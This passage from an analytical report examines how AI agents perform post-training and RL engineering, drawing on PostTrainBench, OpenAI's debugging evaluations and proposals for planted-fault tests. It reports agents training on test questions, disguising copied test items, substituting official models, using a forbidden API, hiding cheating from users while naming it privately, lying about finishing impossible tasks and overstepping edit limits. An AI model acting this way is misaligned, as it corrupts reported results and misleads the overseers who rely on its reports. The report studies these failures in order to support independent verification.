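| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after fine-tuning | 30.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.2 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 62.9 |

Numbers within one column are broadly comparable because the agents used the same type of GPU and the same scaffold, although the models that Gao and colleagues hosted themselves had no web search tool. The fine-tuned agent and GLM-5.2 are effectively tied on the full benchmark, since their half-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs that Rank and colleagues measured for every main agent.

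Scores in different columns can't be compared, because a 53 on the Lite version is about halfway from the base model to the official model, while a 30 on the full version is a weighted average of accuracies.

The first column is hard to compare with the official leaderboard because the setups differed. The GPU was less powerful than the official one, which should lower scores. But the agents had extra help from AutoTrainess, a scaffold that sets out planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging as explicit workflows. They also had local copies of recommended datasets and of resources that earlier agents had used successfully. For GPT-5.5 these differences roughly cancelled, with a total of 27.8 here and 27.2 officially. But for Qwen3-4B alone the figures were 34.6 here and 29.6 officially, so the close totals may be partly a coincidence.

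The same caution applies to Lite scores in OpenAI's system cards. The formula is the same, but a difference in scaffold or hardware could easily change a score by several points, so these scores are best compared with others in the same card. None of these numbers is evidence that a 35-billion-parameter agent (30.0) is now better than Claude Opus 4.6 was in March (23.2).

An agent can also average above 50 on Lite without improving any model on AIME, the target where RL would probably help most. The fine-tuned agent scored 95 on BFCL, 69 on GSM8K, 49 on HumanEval and 0 on AIME.

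### Errors that agents repeat

Gao and colleagues found that frontier models kept making the same few mistakes while producing training sessions. They examined 100 sessions with the AutoTrainess scaffold, and another 100 after adding written guidance about the most common mistakes.

| Error | AutoTrainess alone | With added guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model fails to stop because of wrong end-of-sequence settings | 23 | 14 |
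| More than 90% of the training data is synthetic | 22 | 18 |
| Too little training data | 22 | 3 |
| No final model | 4 | 0 |

Agents typically made the end-of-sequence error when they turned a base model into a chat model and kept the base model's stop token. GPT-5.4 often did this.

With the guidance, the shortage of data almost disappeared, but 14 sessions in 100 still got such settings wrong, even though the guidance told agents to check them. With samples of this size, the drop from 23 to 14 could partly be chance. The data shortage may have been easier to fix because an agent can count its training examples before it starts, while a wrong stop token shows only in the finished model's output, and only if the agent reads it. The same mistake would do more damage in an RL run, because GRPO may have nothing to learn from if no answer ever ends.

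Gao and colleagues also describe agents that tried one recipe after another without looking at what the model was getting wrong. The iteration counts suggest how wasteful this is:

| Agent | Training iterations | Share that improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 586 | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 522 | 21% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after fine-tuning | 175 | 35% |
| GLM-5.2 | 140 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 202 | 49% |

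GPT-5.4 tended to run many small experiments, such as training a low-rank adapter on a few hundred examples or merging models. The agents that ran fewer, better-chosen iterations scored higher. In successful sessions, the first gains usually came from correcting the output format and the stop token, and later gains from reading failed answers and changing the data to address the failures.

This habit would waste a lot of time in RL. Trying another recipe is a tolerable way to search when a run takes twenty minutes and the score is reliable, but RL runs can take hours, and their scores can vary with the random seed. Under those conditions, an agent that doesn't read rollouts will mostly be choosing between recipes based on noisy scores.

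Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed a valid training run in only 15 of the 28 settings, even with AutoTrainess. It often failed to write a training script that ran. After fine-tuning, it completed a valid run in all 28 and improved the base model in 26. So a model can learn the basic skill of getting a training job running from a few hundred good examples.

The choice of examples mattered a lot. Gao and colleagues normally removed both the sessions that showed the bad habits and those that hadn't improved the score. The agent reached 53.3 on the Lite version with both filters, 30.7 when they removed only the sessions with bad habits, and 26.1 when they removed only those without improvement. BFCL, one of just 12 tasks in the test, accounts for more than half of each gap, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Still, a session that raised the score was evidently not always a good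 example of how to train a model.

### Rule-breaking and reported results

PostTrainBench forbids training on the test questions, changing the evaluation script, and submitting any model not trained from the given one. A second agent reads the code from each run and looks for test data in the training set and for substituted models. Flagged runs get the base model's score.

Most runs passed, but rule violations were common enough to matter. Opus 4.6, the best agent in the March results, broke the rules in about one run in seven, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, in second place, had no flagged runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents find more ways to cheat. That may be true, but of the top two agents, only Opus 4.6 fits the pattern.

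An average over all tasks also understates the problem on some of them. Eight of Opus 4.6's twelve flags were for HumanEval, where it had only twelve runs. If each flag belongs to a different run, two thirds of its HumanEval runs were invalid.

Some of the violations look like mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the part of the public BFCL dataset labelled "train", which contains the test questions. Other violations are harder to excuse. Several agents copied test questions into their scripts as supposedly synthetic examples, and Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official instruction-tuned model.

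Some agents broke rules they knew about. The agents regularly wrote in their notes that they must not use test data. One run by GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged a ban on using OpenAI's API to generate training data, then used it for that purpose more than four hours later, after several failed attempts. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then. Long RL jobs would leave even more time for this to happen.

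Mistakes and shortcuts both make an agent's reported number wrong, so the difference hardly matters to someone who receives the result. During a run, the agent measures its progress with a script whose questions it can also download. A model that has memorized those questions will score well, and the agent may report the score in good faith. The flags also can't give an exact rate of cheating, because the judge is a language model and can miss violations or flag ones that didn't happen.

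It is safest for someone other than the agent to measure the final score, using questions the agent never had access to. A person or a separate program should also compare the final training data with the test set and confirm that the submitted weights were trained from the right base model. PostTrainBench can do much of this because it has fixed tests and known base models. In a new alignment experiment, the same agent might write the environment, the reward function and the evaluation. A claim such as "the policy stopped cheating after training" would then depend on code that nobody else has checked.

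Agents sometimes disclose what they did. Gemini 3 Pro once trained a model with the wrong chat template, then relabelled the model's architecture so that the evaluation script would use the same template. It mentioned this in its final message. The other cases show that one can't count on such disclosures.

### Why agents rarely choose RL

The most obvious explanation is the budget, since ten hours on one H100 is little for RL. The Dr. GRPO recipe of Liu and colleagues took more than 20 times as many GPU-hours for a 7B model, though on slower GPUs. On a single GPU, generation and training also have to share memory, and a failed RL run can use up most of the time and leave nothing to submit.

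Yet time didn't seem to be what stopped the agents, since many finished with most of it unused. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged 53 minutes at medium reasoning effort and 99 minutes at high. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit, but dropped it because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour. Opus 4.5 gained little after about five hours. An agent with eight hours left and a model stuck near 0% on AIME could at least have tried a short GRPO run.

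The supply of good examples explains more. Public datasets with worked solutions exist for grade-school mathematics, competition problems, programming and function calling, and SFT on them quickly fixes the formatting problems that hold base models back. RL fixes these problems poorly, because a model that almost never produces a readable answer almost never earns a reward. RL also usually adds less after good SFT; in the corrected comparison of mixed-policy methods, GRPO added only about five points. An expert with ten hours and one GPU might well start with SFT and never get to RL.

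Agents' training data also contains far more SFT than RL. Rank and colleagues note that SFT code is common on the internet, and therefore in pre-training data. Fine-tuning agents on successful sessions could strengthen their habit of using SFT. RSI-Dojo contains many hard mathematics tasks, but sessions on those tasks rarely improved the score within five hours, so the filter removed most of those sessions. The remaining sessions mainly covered problems that quick methods can solve.

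None of this shows that agents could do RL well if they chose to. The evidence for a lack of skill comes mostly from *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, where some tasks did call for online RL, and changing the language model could make the difference between a large improvement and none. The mistakes in SFT also suggest a lack of skill, because an agent that leaves the wrong stop token in place and doesn't read the answers is unlikely to notice a missing temperature or a misaligned mask.

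The budget and the supply of examples are probably enough to explain why agents start with SFT on PostTrainBench. But few go on to RL when SFT has stopped helping and hours remain, and a lack of skill or confidence in RL seems a more likely reason for that. An experiment could separate these causes by giving agents questions and an automatic checker but no worked solutions, and giving half of them a tested RL pipeline as well. If the agents with the pipeline did much better, the difficulty would be in building it. If both groups did badly with plenty of time, the agents would also be failing to run and tune it well.

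## How well agents debug these pipelines, and what a fair test must control

Even with a sound pipeline, an agent has to notice when a run goes wrong and work out why. Since 2025, OpenAI has tested a related skill by giving its models problems that once delayed its own staff. These problems come from research and engineering in general, so the scores are evidence of how well models debug RL only to the extent that it requires similar skills.

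### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

The test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, has 20 problems. Each one delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day and took a team there more than a day to solve. They include unexpected drops in performance, strange training metrics and subtle bugs, and some influenced large training runs or product launches. The agent gets a container with the code and saved records of the run. It has to explain the cause, and OpenAI scores single attempts.

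Scores stayed very low. In November 2025, OpenAI reported "meaningful gains" for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2-Codex has the highest score in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, at 8.33%. Of the three models compared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, at 5.8%, so GPT-5.5 scored no higher than that. The system cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra report no scores because OpenAI had dropped the test.

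On 20 problems, scores of 8.33% and 5.8% correspond to 1.67 and 1.16 problems solved, so they are presumably averages over repeated attempts. An agent would score 8.33% if it always solved one problem and solved another two times in three. The scores differ by about half a problem, which is far too little to rank the models.

By the time of GPT-5.6, agents scored close to the maximum on Monorepo-Bench, in which they implement a described change in a large internal codebase and hidden tests check the result. Implementing a specified change seems to have been much easier for them than finding an unknown fault.

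Part of that contrast may come from a flaw in OpenAI-Proof Q&A. When OpenAI dropped the test, it said that some of the problems weren't solvable under the test conditions, but not how many. If half were unsolvable, an agent that scored 8.33% would have solved 16.7% of the solvable problems. If three quarters were unsolvable, it would have solved a third. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that agents debug badly.

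Missing tools may be one reason some problems had no solution. The published description mentions code and saved records but no way to launch a new training run. The original team could presumably rerun a job with one setting changed, which is how engineers confirm many causes.

The problems are private, which helps keep their answers off the internet but also means that only OpenAI can check the problems and the grading. OpenAI had included the test in at least four system cards before it reported that some of the problems were unsolvable. In September 2026, it also revised some of Astra's scores on medical questions, 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured that evaluation.

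### The internal debugging evaluation

OpenAI still uses its other test of this kind, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation. It contains 41 real bugs from research experiments at the company, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%, not a significant improvement on GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and its sibling model Terra improved meaningfully on both earlier models, and that Astra scored 78.05%.

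That figure matches solving 32 of the 41 bugs. If each bug counts as one independent trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 91%. The rise since GPT-5.5 is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. That score also leaves Astra below the level OpenAI treats as indicating "High" capability in AI self-improvement, which it defines as equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer.

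GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on this debugging evaluation and at most 5.8% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Some of the difference may come from the unsolvable problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A, and its other problems had held up whole teams. The standard for success may also differ. When OpenAI broke the debugging results down by how long each problem would have taken a researcher, it counted any help that would have unblocked the researcher, including a partial explanation. Even by this generous standard, GPT-5.5 was less reliable on problems that would have taken longer.

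A partial explanation is useful to a researcher who will finish the debugging, but less useful when an agent runs the experiment alone. If the agent correctly reports that the importance ratios are wrong but then lowers the learning rate instead of restoring the missing temperature, the run may look healthier and still train on the wrong distribution.

A harder problem with applying these results to silent faults is that somebody at OpenAI had already noticed each bug. An agent asked to debug a broken experiment knows that there is something to find, but people may never ask it to debug an RL run whose reward curve is rising.

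The evaluation also has six tasks that come closer to this situation. The agent has to rediscover misaligned behaviour, or a badly built training environment, that OpenAI found in real experiments, without being told what to look for. Each task is worth 17 percentage points, so the score can't be precise, but their design is a better model for alignment research than the 41 bugs.

### What people supplied when agents did research engineering

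Companies also describe agents doing research outside of tests. In the most relevant case, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a short prompt telling it to find suitable training configurations, choose GPUs, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly. Sol then post-trained Luna, a smaller, already pre-trained model.

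Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later added that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol had to adapt it to the smaller model and run the job. Liu estimated that this would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

That is a lot of work to save, but OpenAI's staff had already built the pipeline and used it on a larger model, so they had probably found most of the faults that would have stopped Sol. The instruction to check that everything was running correctly is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a pipeline with a misaligned mask can run without crashing. The account doesn't mention any silent faults that Sol found or missed.

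The tasks in OpenAI's system cards can be compared in the same way:

| Task | What people supplied | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training Luna | Most of the configuration, a training script, GPUs | Adapt the setup, launch it and check that it ran |
| NanoGPT | A working training program, one H100, a target score | Reach the target in less time |
| KernelGen 1P | A development environment, reference material, tests of speed and correctness | Write a correct, faster kernel |
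| PostTrainBench Lite | A base model, one H100, cached datasets, a target benchmark | Choose and run a whole post-training recipe |
| Debugging evaluation | A research experiment with a real bug | Find and resolve the bug |

Sol did well in the first three rows. In the first, it inherited a recipe and could save two researchers two weeks, and in the next two it could use a number to check quickly whether it had succeeded. It struggled on PostTrainBench Lite, where it had to develop its own recipe and often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI says Sol can't yet reliably design and execute full recipes.

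A kernel test can also miss a fault that matters in RL. If the test accepts any output within a small tolerance of the reference, a faster kernel that adds numbers in a different order would pass but could still widen the mismatch between the generation and training engines.

Other figures from the companies are weaker evidence of debugging ability. According to The Decoder, Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an OpenAI index, but the index combines debugging with kernel optimization, machine learning experiments and improving another model, so the score could have risen without any improvement in debugging. OpenAI's researchers also more than doubled their previous peak in daily tokens generated per person, but OpenAI acknowledges that such usage figures don't directly measure research progress. Usage would also rise if an agent kept retraining a model with the same wrong stop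 token.

The Decoder also summarizes Anthropic's June 2026 account, in which Claude handles the incremental work between major changes of approach, and people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. This division of work doesn't show how often Claude's training code was wrong, or how much of the pipeline Anthropic's engineers had already built and tested.

Outside tests give reasons to check an agent's own account of its work. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, detected so much cheating by Sol on its software tasks that it did not consider the result a robust measure of the model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute gave models machine learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI's summary of the institute's findings, Sol often played down or left out its cheating when describing its solution to the user, while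 calling it cheating in its private reasoning.

The institute also looked for deliberate sabotage of AI safety research. It found no confirmed case of Sol starting sabotage unprompted, but warns that the tests covered few scenarios and that Sol sometimes recognized them as tests. On this evidence, someone who delegates an RL experiment has more reason to worry about honest mistakes and shortcuts than about deliberate sabotage.

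### Planting a fault and grading the diagnosis

A fair test of fault-finding in RL would start with working pipelines and plant faults that don't crash them, such as a loss mask shifted by one place, a missing sampling temperature, a $k_1$ penalty differentiated as a loss, or a tensor left out of weight synchronization. Before using a fault, designers should confirm that the run finishes and produces plausible curves. They should also check that the fault damages training, because some deviations, such as using the sample standard deviation with a fixed group size, are nearly harmless.

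The experience with OpenAI-Proof Q&A suggests another check. Someone who doesn't know the answer should try to find each fault with the same files, GPUs and time as the agent. If nobody can, agents may fail the problem because they lack information rather than skill.

A fair test should require the agent to name the cause as well as improve the result. If only the final score counts, an agent can do well by training longer, using more data, or adding truncated importance sampling, which may hide a missing temperature without correcting it. Scoring only the diagnosis would let the agent list every suspicious line in the program and be right about one of them. Limiting the agent to one main diagnosis, with a stated confidence and the measurement that supports it, would prevent this.

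Graders can then test the diagnosis by repairing only the named cause and rerunning the check that failed. OpenAI does something similar in SEC-bench Pro, where agents look for security flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines. The public grader couldn't accurately detect whether an agent had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI added a second agent that reads the first agent's work and checks whether repairing the target source files makes the first agent's demonstration of the flaw fail.

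The test should also measure how the agent behaves before it has an answer. When OpenAI replayed internal coding sessions with GPT-5.5, it found the model more likely than GPT-5.4 Thinking to ignore limits on which code it could change, and to take action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all the misbehaviour was low severity. But an agent that edits five settings while investigating a fault can make it impossible to tell afterwards which change mattered.

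Testers should tell some agents that the run may contain a fault, and tell others only to run the experiment and report the result. If an agent finds 80% of faults when warned and 20% when not, it knows how to debug but rarely suspects that it needs to. A better checklist might fix that, but it wouldn't be enough for an agent that does badly in both conditions.

### Healthy pipelines and unfamiliar bugs

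A fair test must include healthy pipelines, because otherwise it would not penalize an agent that always reports a fault. Suppose an agent reports a fault in 80% of faulty pipelines and 30% of healthy ones. If 20 of a research group's 100 pipelines are faulty, the agent raises 16 correct alarms and 24 false ones, so 60% of its alarms waste the group's time. Worse, it may break healthy pipelines by trying to repair them.

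Agents can invent an answer when there isn't one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI, the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. An agent asked to find the fault in a pipeline that has none faces a similarly impossible task, and the correct answer is that there is no fault.

The healthy pipelines should include some that look broken. A GRPO loss near zero, an importance ratio that drifts from 1 after several updates and a disappointing final score can all be normal. So can unusual settings, such as the clipping value of 10 in DeepSeek-R1. An agent can work out that these are harmless if it understands the calculation, but will report them as faults if it knows only which settings are common.

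The planted bugs must also be ones the agent can't recall from its training data. The DeepSpeed bug that dropped most of the gradient now has a public explanation and fix, so an agent might recognize the faulty line without diagnosing anything. Astra did something similar on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which agents turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It failed to exploit a flaw that had been described to it, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to complete the attack. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated the score and built a second version using only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends.

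The same approach would work for RL code, although the bugs would need regular replacement as they age. Designers could also invent faults and plant them in privately written pipelines. If they modify a public package instead, an agent with internet access can download the original and find the planted line by comparing files, without understanding RL. Cutting off the internet prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because a competent engineer would search the package's issue pages early on. Reporting results both with and without internet access would be reasonable.

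### How many runs and how many bugs

Repeats matter for two separate measurements. One is how much a fault lowers the trained model's score, which the designers need in order to choose faults, and which an agent needs if it tries to find a fault by comparing scores. The number of runs for each version of the pipeline is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs with different seeds and $\delta$ is the drop in score that the fault causes. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If runs vary by 3 points and the fault costs 3 points, the standard deviation and the drop cancel, and $n$ is 15.7. So the comparison needs about 16 runs with the fault and 16 without. (Allowing for the fact that the standard deviation is itself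 an estimate raises this to 17.)

With three runs of each version, the comparison would detect the fault less than a quarter of the time. If the drop were half as large, at 1.5 points, the comparison would need 63 runs of each version. If one run takes 216 GPU-hours, as it did with the Dr. GRPO recipe, 32 runs take about 6,900 GPU-hours.

In most projects, an agent doesn't have enough compute for that, and it often doesn't need to do it. The missing temperature shows up in the importance ratios of one saved batch, and sampling noise doesn't matter there because both engines process the same tokens. On a test with a limited GPU budget, agents that look for a quantity with a known correct value would therefore do better than agents that keep launching runs and comparing the final scores.

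The other measurement is how often an agent finds faults. To distinguish an agent that finds 50% from one that finds 70%, with the same error rates as above, a test needs about 90 independent problems per agent. With 41 problems, the size of OpenAI's debugging set, it can reliably distinguish 50% from about 78% or more. These figures are rough, because giving both agents the same problems makes the comparison more precise, but they show why the lack of a significant difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking doesn't mean the two were equally good.

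Repeating each problem helps separate luck from skill, but ten attempts at each of nine bugs are much less informative than one attempt at each of 90. An agent that knows about chat templates will succeed on a template bug every time, and repeating that bug doesn't test whether the agent can find a stale cache. The test should therefore include bugs from every part of the pipeline and report results for each part as well as a total.

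### Whether managed services will make the skill unnecessary

One could object that agents will soon have little need for this skill. Maintained packages already provide tested code for most of the pipeline, and managed training services take over more of it. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, for example, runs generation and training on the company's machines, while the customer's program controls the process through function calls. Specialists can then handle kernels, number formats and weight synchronization once for all customers. Sol's work on Luna supports the objection, because the agent was useful without having to develop a recipe from scratch.

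The objection is largely right for experiments that change only the data or the prompts. Researchers and agents both have fewer chances to introduce a fault when they use a well-tested pipeline without modifying it. An experiment on reward hacking, for example, doesn't need new weight-transfer code if working code is available.

Maintained code can still be wrong. DeepSpeed dropped gradients, TRL's default precision settings caused phantom clipping, and vLLM V1 returned a different kind of log-probability by default. In a central service, such a fault affects every customer until the provider fixes it for all of them. Customers may also be unable to swap an engine or go back to an older version, which are among the most useful ways to locate a fault, but they can still run most of the quick checks.

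The objection is weakest for alignment experiments, because these often change parts that a standard pipeline would hold fixed. A study of over-optimization varies the KL penalty. A study of reward hacking needs a reward that the policy can exploit, and a study of whether training makes reasoning less faithful has to control which tokens the grader sees and which tokens receive an advantage. If the policy interacts with a monitor or other models, the researcher also has to decide how to build and mask multi-turn rollouts. Each of these changes requires new code, and a silent fault in that code would change the study's conclusion.

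A service also can't always recognize a fault, because the correct behaviour depends on the experiment. For example, letting the grader read the policy's reasoning is a serious error in one study and the intended treatment in another. Anthropic did this by accident, despite having far more engineering support than most research groups, and more reliable kernels would not have prevented it.

A fair test could measure how much a managed service helps by having some agents build on a sound service while others manage the engines themselves. Both groups would face planted faults in the reward, masks, advantages and KL term, and the second group would also face faults in precision and weight synchronization. If agents on the service still missed most of the faults in the shared parts, better infrastructure would not be enough to let them run alignment experiments alone.
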